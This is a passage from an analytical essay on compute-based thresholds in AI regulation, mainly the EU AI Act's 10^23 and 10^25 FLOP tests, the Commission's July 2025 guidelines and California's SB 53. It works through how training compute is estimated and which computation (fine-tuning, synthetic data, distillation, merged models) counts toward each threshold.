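The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission designate individual models as posing systemic risk. The Act's *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, requires the Commission to consider a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data set, the amount of compute used to train it, and its kinds of input and output. The Commission must also consider the model's benchmark results, how autonomously it works, which tools it can access and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access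 to it.

A developer knows some of these facts before training, but cannot tell from them whether the Commission will designate its model. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", and the annex sets no weights or minimum score. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. Under Article 52, a provider can request reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give reasons that have arisen since. The article has no procedure for asking in advance whether the Commission will designate a model. A lawyer can therefore tell a client that designation is unlikely, but cannot rule it out.

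Guidance could narrow this uncertainty, and the European Commission has said that it intends to clarify further how it will classify models. But an internal Commission document lowered the priority of the designation criteria for 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the same document made a review of the compute threshold a priority, and that the Commission might still adopt the criteria that year.

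Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that it is unclear which models the Commission should evaluate for high-impact capabilities, and that its staff cannot examine them all. He therefore expects the 10^25 threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides an actual cutoff.

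User numbers are as exact as a compute threshold but become available much later. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT under that law on 31 August 2026, almost four years after its launch, and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The delay does less harm there than it would in a law about training, because most of a platform's duties concern a service that is still running, whereas a developer cannot go back and secure a training run that ended years ago.

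### One developer under four tests

A hypothetical developer approves a plan on 1 October 2025 to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed Clark assumed, this takes about 52 million chip-hours, or 109 days. Training runs from 5 January to 24 April 2026. The developer finishes its evaluations on 5 June and releases the model on 15 June. The model passes 10,000 business users in October, and a regulator designates it on 1 December. The table shows when the developer would learn whether the law covers it if each test were the only one in the law.

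| Test | What settles it | Date of the answer | Compared with the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | The training plan | 1 October 2025 | Three months before |
| Compute cost above $100 million, at prices on the first day | The rental price of chips | 5 January 2026 | The same day |
| A set score on a test of dangerous capabilities | The developer's evaluations | 5 June 2026 | Five months after |
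| Designation after an overall assessment | The regulator's decision | 1 December 2026 | Eleven months after |

Whether the run meets the cost test depends on the hourly price used. At Clark's $2 an hour, the run costs $104 million and the law applies. At the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler assumed, it costs $94 million and the law does not apply. Under Michigan's pricing method, the developer could not calculate the cost until 24 April.

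If the run were ten times smaller, the cost test would be as clear as the compute test. The run would cost about $10 million, and no plausible change in rental prices would bring that near $100 million, so the lawyer could give the answer in October. The smaller size would help much less under the other two tests. A smaller model is less likely to reach the capability score, but the developer would still have to run the evaluations to be sure. Under the designation test, the developer would never get a definite "no", because a regulator that did nothing on 1 December could still act in January.

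### When capability stops following compute

An early answer is of limited use if the threshold selects the wrong models. Newsom raised one version of this objection when he worried about small, specialised models. Caputo argues more broadly that compute may be becoming less closely related to capability, even among the leading general-purpose models.

Thresholds such as 10^25 rest on the idea that models improve mainly because developers put more compute and data into pre-training. Caputo, writing in early 2025, cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. One possible cause is a shortage of text. Leading models were using about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion. That leaves room for a few more generations of growth at most, and less if much of the remaining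 text is of poor quality. Yet models kept improving, partly because developers had learned to make them reason at length before answering.

If that continued, a model could become much more capable without more pre-training. Caputo adds that a ceiling on pre-training would let other companies catch up. They would all use about the same amount of compute, so a threshold at that level would cover many developers without showing which of them had made the dangerous advance. Caputo presents this as one possible future and acknowledges that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training was reaching its limits.

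The objection is strongest against a law that counts only pre-training. Caputo tentatively reads the AI Act this way, but the Act's total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, so much of the compute used to teach a model to reason counts towards the threshold. The total excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer its users. Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute is still informative, because when two models use the same amount of compute to answer, the one trained with more compute tends to do better.

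Legislators could close the gap by also counting the compute used in deployment. Caputo suggests that cloud companies could report unusually heavy use, but warns that this would be more intrusive and might not work technically. Counting deployment compute would also remove the main advantage of a compute threshold for companies, which is that a developer can calculate the total from its training plan. Compute used after release depends on how many people use the model and what they ask.

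The more common reply is that compute need only be a first filter, as Heim and Koessler had argued. Bommasani and colleagues broadly agree but are more sceptical. They think lawmakers should not use compute thresholds alone and should use them, if at all, to identify with little effort developers that may deserve a closer look. They add that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is hard to account for, which is another reason for caution. Some of this caution was missing from the account of their report that companies could read on Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The blog said that compute thresholds "may be the 'most attractive option'", but in the report that phrase compares compute only with other measures of cost, such as dollars or the size of the data set.

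A compute threshold works as a first filter for harmless models above it, because a closer look can clear them, but it misses dangerous models below it, which never get that look. The filter argument is therefore a better response to Newsom's complaint about burdening large systems with harmless uses than to his complaint about small, dangerous models. To catch those models, a law needs a second route, such as designation under Annex XIII, and any such route leaves companies below the threshold less certain whether the law covers them.

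Moving the threshold as algorithms improve would also help, though it would make planning somewhat harder. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They criticise SB 1047 for allowing only inflation adjustments, but this criticism seems mistaken, since the archived text let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027.

To keep changes predictable, Arnold and Bernardo recommend regular reviews, consistent timetables and a clause limiting how far an update can go. For example, a legislature could confine future updates to the most advanced models in at least one field. A developer could then plan for a new threshold from a known date, within known limits. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the measure altogether. That would be much harder to plan for, because a company can leave a margin for a lower compute threshold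 but cannot calculate how its model will score on a measure nobody has chosen yet.

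## How training compute is counted and estimated

A developer can estimate training compute by recording how long its chips ran and how much of their capacity they used, or by calculating how many operations the model's design requires. The European Commission describes both methods in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, and they usually give similar totals. Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder. The annex has about a page of rules on this, and California's SB 53 has one sentence.

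### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

N and L come from the developer's logs. H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists an H100's 8-bit speed as about twice its 16-bit speed. If a developer trained in 8-bit and measured its utilisation against the 8-bit speed, but entered the 16-bit speed for H, it would report about half the true total.

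Utilisation is the hardest of the four for outsiders to estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at between 20 and 60 per cent for most language models. It is below 100 per cent because chips have to wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

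The utilisation rate assumed in an estimate can determine whether a model reaches the 10^23 FLOP threshold, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published a draft of the guidelines for comment. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* included an image model whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The developer could look up the actual utilisation, but the AI Office had to assume a figure. It used 56 per cent and got 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the final guidelines, the Commission assumed 50 per cent for an image model with the same reported hours, which gives just under 1.1 × 10^23. At 46 per cent, the model would fall below the threshold.

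### The architecture method

The architecture method multiplies the number of passes the model makes through its training data by the number of operations in each pass. For a dense transformer, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The transformer is the design behind almost all current language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6PD in total, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

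This formula is convenient for planning because a developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before training. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could use up to about 16.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP, or fewer if it needs some of that compute for later training.

The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, and this omitted part grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked the effect on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of its training on texts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

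A developer that trains mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count. The Commission's footnote is little help in identifying such cases, because it allows the short formula when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of any model with a billion parameters. The footnote appears to be mistaken, since the scaling-laws paper it cites applies the test to the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.

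### Both methods on one model

The AI Office's draft applies both methods to an unnamed language model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The developer's documentation reports 3,456 hours on A100 chips for every 300 billion tokens, or about 35,000 hours in total, at 56 per cent utilisation.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × 1.1 billion × 3 trillion | 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP |
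| Hardware | 35,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion FLOP per second × 56% | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP |

The results differ by only about 7 per cent because the developer published its utilisation. An outsider who assumed 30 per cent would have got 1.1 × 10^22, little more than half the architecture estimate.

The two methods usually agree less closely. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean to decide whether a model is above the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation and lets providers use any method that is accurate enough. Two estimates seem more useful as a check than as an average. If one method gives 10^25 and the other 2 × 10^25, the developer has probably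 made a mistake, and averaging would hide it.

Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design. But chip logs record all the work the chips did, including work the law does not count. If a chip runs two jobs at once, the developer cannot easily separate them afterwards.

### What belongs in the total

The Commission defines training compute differently for the 10^23 test and the 10^25 threshold, so a provider cannot use one total for both. For the 10^23 test, only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as generating private training data.

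California's definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, covers the "original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The table compares this with the Commission's rules for the 10^25 threshold.

| Computation | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
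| Reinforcement learning | Parameter updates count | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No rule |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Does not count | No rule |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | No rule |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Do not count | No rule |
| Training models that are merged into the final one | Counts | No rule |
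| Training a larger model used for distillation | Does not count | No rule |
| Training reward models | Does not count | No rule |
| Low-precision operations | Count in full | No separate rule |
| Integer operations | No rule | Count |

California's statute has no specific rule for computation used to generate data, but that computation might still count. The statute lists what the total "shall include", which leaves room for items not on the list, and it defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that generating data is separate from training, while an enforcer could argue that it is part of training.

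### Training after the main run

Fine-tuning used to add little to total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of it took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, or 1 per cent of pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from scores on them, can take much more. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training after the main run took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length.

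Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind, reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If those rates continued, reasoning training would soon use more compute than pre-training. A developer that counted only pre-training could then greatly underestimate its total training compute.

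Reinforcement learning is also harder to count, because much of the computation happens before any parameter changes. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models now learn in a similar way from their own answers.

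The Commission's annex has no explicit rule for counting the compute used to generate these answers. That compute clearly contributes to the model's capabilities, so it should count towards the 10^25 threshold under the general rule. It is less certain whether it contributes "directly" to parameter updates and so counts towards the 10^23 threshold. California's statute names reinforcement learning, and the most natural reading of that term covers the whole process, including generating the answers.

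The EU and California differ in how they treat a company that fine-tunes a model someone else trained. In the EU, the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California has no such fraction, and *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) says that SB 53 appears to add the original developer's compute to the fine-tuner's. On that reading, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, if the combined total passed 10^26 operations. Airbnb could not check the total, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute.

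### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If it is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples the developer threw away. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the forward passes for all 100 count.

Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than the training itself. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of equal length, keeps 10, and trains on those once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. For each parameter and each token of sample length, generation takes 200 operations and training takes 60, for a total of 260. If the compute for generating the 90 discarded samples did not count, the total would be 80.

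Erben and colleagues recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count, while acknowledging that Recital 111 of the AI Act names it. They compare it to human-written text, which a developer can store and reuse for other models. A company that buys a dataset also cannot know how many samples the seller discarded. The AI Office's draft allowed reasonable estimates in such cases. The final annex has no equivalent sentence, but it lets providers choose their method and requires them to document their assumptions.

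Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, and describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. Adding a quarter to the compute count would put a developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP over a threshold of 10^25, but would leave one at 5 × 10^24 well below it.

The Commission made an exception for public data for a practical reason, which is that a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. But the exception also gives providers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that had used 2 × 10^24 of that to generate private synthetic data could apparently get down to 9 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, by publishing the data. The annex sets no date by which the data must be public.

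### Discarded runs and repeated work

Developers usually run many experiments before they train the model they release. The Commission excludes computation that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training technique. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches of training, under counting rules based on the *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Excluding this computation helps companies plan, because nobody knows in advance how many experiments will fail. It also means that two developers with equal totals may have used very different amounts of compute on research.

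The annex has no specific rule for a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. The steps between the last save and the crash do not contribute to the final model, but they appear in the chip logs. The amount of compute lost this way is probably small. Llama 3's training had a hardware failure about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only 1 per cent.

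To save memory, a developer can delete intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The Commission excludes the extra two operations. California has no such exclusion, so if every operation the chips perform counts there, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula might have a total of 1.07 × 10^26.

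### Merged models

A developer can combine several trained models into one by averaging their parameters, or start a new model from the parameters of an old one. In both cases, the Commission adds the compute used to train the earlier models to the new model's total. Erben and colleagues agree about merging, but add that any shared starting point should count only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 10^24 to train each of two specialised versions, and merges them. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the base counts once and 1.4 × 10^25 if it counts twice. The annex does not address this directly, but counting the base once seems right, since the developer trained it only once.

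Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component's compute when a model is assembled from existing ones without averaging. Combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then give a count of 10^25, whereas adding their compute gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues argue that combining existing abilities does not necessarily create new ones, but concede that developers could use this approach to hide compute. The Commission's rule of adding the components' compute prevents this, but sometimes overstates what the combined model can do. Under SB 53, merging might be a "material modification", but the statute leaves unclear how much of each earlier model's compute to add.

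### Low-precision and integer operations

Under the Commission's guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision. Training in 8-bit numbers is cheaper but takes as many operations, so it doesn't help a developer stay under a threshold. Erben and colleagues support this treatment because higher precision makes a model only marginally better for the same number of operations.

California counts integer operations, but it is less clear whether Europe does. The AI Act's definition mentions only floating-point numbers, and the annex has no rule for integers. This makes little practical difference while developers train mainly in floating-point formats, but a model trained largely with integer arithmetic could have a much lower total in Europe than in California.

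BitNet is an experimental design that restricts most parameters to two values and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. But they get this figure by dividing 6 by the energy saving, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. If the additions remain, removing the multiplications would only about halve the count. The AI Act's definition may have a larger effect, because under it additions on whole numbers might not count at all.

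### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks, so most of their parameters are not used for that token. Erben and colleagues therefore count only active parameters, as did the AI Office's draft.

The final annex defines P as the "total number of model parameters". This could mislead developers of mixture-of-experts models, because the formula applies only to "some dense" language models. These developers should instead use the general method and count the operations in each pass. For example, suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen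 times as much and above the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the additional operations never took place. California's statute has no specific rule for such models, but its wording also refers to operations used.

The hardware method avoids this trap as long as the developer measures utilisation correctly, since idle parameters use almost no computing time.

### Distillation

Epoch AI identifies three sources of compute in distillation: training the smaller "student" model, training the larger "teacher", and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. The choice of which sources to count can affect the total more than any measurement error.

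Suppose a student model with 50 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher model has a trillion parameters, all active, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. It processes the student's 15 trillion tokens once to produce the outputs.

| What counts | Added compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.5 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
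| Training the teacher | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The student is below both thresholds on the first count, above the European one on the second and above both on the third.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The annex has no separate rule for the compute used to run the teacher, but the teacher's outputs contribute to the student's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. The second total is therefore probably the right one in the EU. Erben and colleagues would also count running the teacher but not training it. The result depends heavily on the teacher's design. If only 100 billion of its parameters were active at a time, running it would add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would stay below 10^25.

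It is also unclear how the rules apply when the same company trains both the teacher and the student. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a student counted as a continuation of its teacher, it would share the teacher's status regardless of its own compute total. The annex seems to allow that the two could be separate models, because its exclusion applies "whether or not" the parent is the same model.

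The argument for counting the teacher's training is that it largely determines what the student can learn. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Developers now use distillation for leading models too. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth. But if a teacher's whole training run counted, every student of a very large model would be above the threshold, including tiny ones that had learned little. The Commission's exclusion avoids this but leaves some highly capable students below the threshold.

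Curl points out that California's statute leaves open whether a teacher model's compute counts toward the student's total, and suggests that the state may need to count it. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model and release only a smaller one with similar abilities. But this loophole is limited, since a company that trains a teacher above 10^26 is already a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher, though it might not owe a transparency report for the student. A company that distils another developer's model could escape coverage entirely, and would also be the least able to find out how much compute the teacher took.

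### When an error matters

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent. The AI Office's draft had presumed shortcuts valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. The wider margin is more realistic for an estimate made before training, when the developer does not yet know its utilisation or how much later training it will do. But it is somewhat at odds with the requirement to report the total to two significant figures, since a notified 2.3 × 10^25 could mean anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25.

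With a 30% margin of error, an estimate of 10^25 covers true values from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25, a factor of 1.86. An error of this size can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold only if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. Several models are in that band, including Inflection-2 and the models from Mistral, Saudi Aramco and Huawei that Epoch AI put just above the threshold. GPT-4, at about twice the threshold, is outside it.

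The margin of error does not change the threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 before training does not have to notify the Commission yet, even though the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25. But it must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if it learns that the total has passed or will pass 10^25.

Choices about what to count can change a model's compute total by much more than the margin. In the examples above, counting the discarded synthetic samples raises the total by half an order of magnitude, and counting the teacher's outputs raises it by almost 0.9 orders of magnitude. Adding the teacher's training brings the increase to 1.7 orders of magnitude, enough to take a model from below the European threshold to above the American one. Better measurement cannot settle such cases, because the developer may know every figure exactly but not which ones to include.

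California's definition does not specify a margin of error. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations has to decide how much room to leave below the threshold for errors in its estimate and for computation that the statute might include.

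## July 2025: how the European Commission's guidelines settled who is in scope

The AI Act attaches legal consequences to training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations, but it sets no compute threshold for the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model. It defines these models only in words, so a developer that knows its training compute still cannot tell from the Act whether its coding assistant or speech model performs a wide enough range of tasks to be covered.

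The European Commission tried to close this gap with guidelines published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines set out the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, a rule for companies that modify someone else's model, and a procedure for models above 10^25.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

The Act comes closest to a numerical threshold in Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general. The AI Office pointed out in its April 2025 consultation paper that the recital does not specify how much data is large. A single compute threshold could get around this by covering both parameters and data. The AI Office also considered benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, but thought them too immature to use for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

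The April paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which the AI Office took to be typical for models with a billion parameters. The Commission raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines and explained why in a footnote. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the first figure only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

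At six operations per parameter per token, training a billion-parameter model takes 10^22 FLOP for about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 for about 17 trillion. The Commission had therefore raised its reading of "a large amount of data" tenfold, mostly because it looked at different models.

The final guidelines rely on eight unnamed models, whose totals run from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. These models fit the recital only loosely. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, is the only one clearly below the threshold. The smallest has 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but it is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A company that checks only its model's parameter count could easily misjudge whether the model is in scope.

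The Commission also changed what a model must be able to generate. The April test covered models that generate text or images. The July test added speech and video, but counted images and video only if the model generates them from text. The Commission explained that it put language first because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

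The July guidelines also made a less visible change to the legal status of the test. In April it was a rebuttable presumption that worked in both directions, so a model below 10^22 was presumed not to be general-purpose. In July it became "an indicative criterion". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the presumptions had gone, although one paragraph on modified models still uses the word. The Commission did not explain the change. A likely reason is that a legal presumption needs a basis in the Act, which contains one for 10^25 but none for 10^23. Without the presumption, companies on both sides of the threshold no longer have a rule that settles who has to bring evidence.

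The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. A month earlier, Epoch AI had counted 33 above 10^25, so the lower threshold covered at least six times as many models. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find the test fairly easy to apply. That is probably true for a developer that knows how much compute it used, but Epoch AI, working from outside, was unsure about more than a third of the 327 models.

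### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines work through a series of hypothetical models, nearly all trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the 10^23 test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Model for generating speech from text | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
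| Model for generating music from prompts with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Model for sharpening images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it can do only that |
| Model for playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No, if it can do only that |
| Model for simulating weather | 10^24 | No | No, if it can do only that |

Compute does little to determine which models in this table are covered. Every model at 10^24 is far above the threshold, and the first differs from the other five in how many different things it can do. For ordinary language models, high compute and a wide range of tasks usually go together, so the developer of a chatbot at 10^24 can be nearly certain that the Act applies. The developer of a specialised model has to judge whether its range of tasks is narrow, a question the Act's definition had left open.

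The image-sharpening example also seems to contain a mistake. The Commission writes that the model meets the test because it can generate images, but the July test requires a model to generate images from text. The sentence seems to be left over from April, when any image generator qualified. The mistake does not affect the outcome, since a model that only sharpens images is too narrow to qualify anyway.

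Coding models are a harder case. In April, the AI Office gave the example of a model trained only on code with 10^23 FLOP, and suggested that its developer could rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and add a footnote that "text" includes code. A code-only model above 10^23 FLOP therefore meets the test, and its developer can no longer cite an official example to argue that the model is narrow. However, the Commission has not said that such models are general-purpose.

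The exception for capable models below the threshold is likely to matter more as training methods improve, because developers will be able to build capable chatbots with less compute. A company that trained such a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be unwise to conclude from the compute figure alone that it is out of scope.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many European companies adapt existing models, usually by fine-tuning, instead of training their own from scratch. The Act does not specify when such a company, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, it becomes one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the guidelines treat a change as significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

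Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of which is 2.4 × 10^23. A medical software company then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 billion tokens of clinical text. This takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so the company is not a provider by this measure. To become one, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used.

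The same company would have been covered under the April paper. In it, the AI Office proposed a threshold for modifiers of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the general-purpose threshold, whatever the size of the original model. Orrick's comparison describes the threshold for modifiers as unchanged, but in this example the final rule sets it 80 times higher. The Commission used a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have treated identical modifications differently depending on the size of the model.

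The rule is stricter when the modifier does not know the original total and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Suppose the software company had used a trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the original developer had not published how much data it used. The fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, so the company counts as a provider. If it had known the true total, it would not have been covered, because it used less than 7 per cent of that amount.

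This is because each fallback is a third of the lowest total normally found in its class. A modifier can therefore gain much by obtaining the original figure, and might ask for it in the licence. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online service also can't be sure that it counts as the modifier, since the Commission may assign that role to the developer. The Commission decides this case by case, and who controls the model's parameters may be an important factor.

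Most modifiers that become providers have duties only for the modification. They must document what they changed and account for the data they added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of heavier duties. In April, the AI Office assumed that few modifications, if any, had reached its proposed threshold for these heavier duties.

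The final rule also seems to have opened a gap. The April version would have given a modifier the heavier duties if it started from a model below 10^25 FLOP and pushed the combined total above it. The July guidelines have no such rule for modifiers. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the result has 1.05 × 10^25. The second company used only 31 per cent of the original compute, so it does not meet the indicative criterion for becoming a provider, and the first company never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the fraction is only an indication. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, accordingly treats significant change as the core test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. The Commission is less careful in its FAQ, where it says modifiers become providers "specifically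 when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

A company can become a provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the European market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. That company's duties then depend on how much compute the original developer used.

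### Above 10^25, step by step

The Act sets the compute threshold for the most capable models, and the European Commission's guidelines explain the procedure around it. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP over 140 days, starting on 1 April, at a steady 10^23 FLOP a day.

If a developer estimates that its model's total training compute is above the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it reached the figure. A developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify yet, but later updates could change that. In its April 2025 paper, the AI Office was willing to count a large enough update as a new model, but the final guidelines treat every update by the same provider as part of the original model. Three updates of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each would therefore take the model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the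 threshold. A provider might dispute counting updates made after release, because Recital 111 refers to computation used "prior to deployment".

A developer can contest the classification in its notification, and its most promising argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It can support this argument with benchmark results or, before training, with forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission also advises developers to describe the model's design, data and training methods. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

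A developer just above 10^25 should find this easier as the field advances, because the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 30 times what the developer in this example plans to use. But the developer cannot rely on its own safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

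Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision. In this example, the model passes 10^25 around 10 July, and the heavier duties apply from that day unless the Commission has already accepted the arguments. If it accepts them on 1 September, the duties end when the developer is told, after it has spent more than seven weeks complying with rules that turned out to be unnecessary. To avoid this, the developer would have needed a favourable decision before 10 July, when much of its evidence would have been forecasts.

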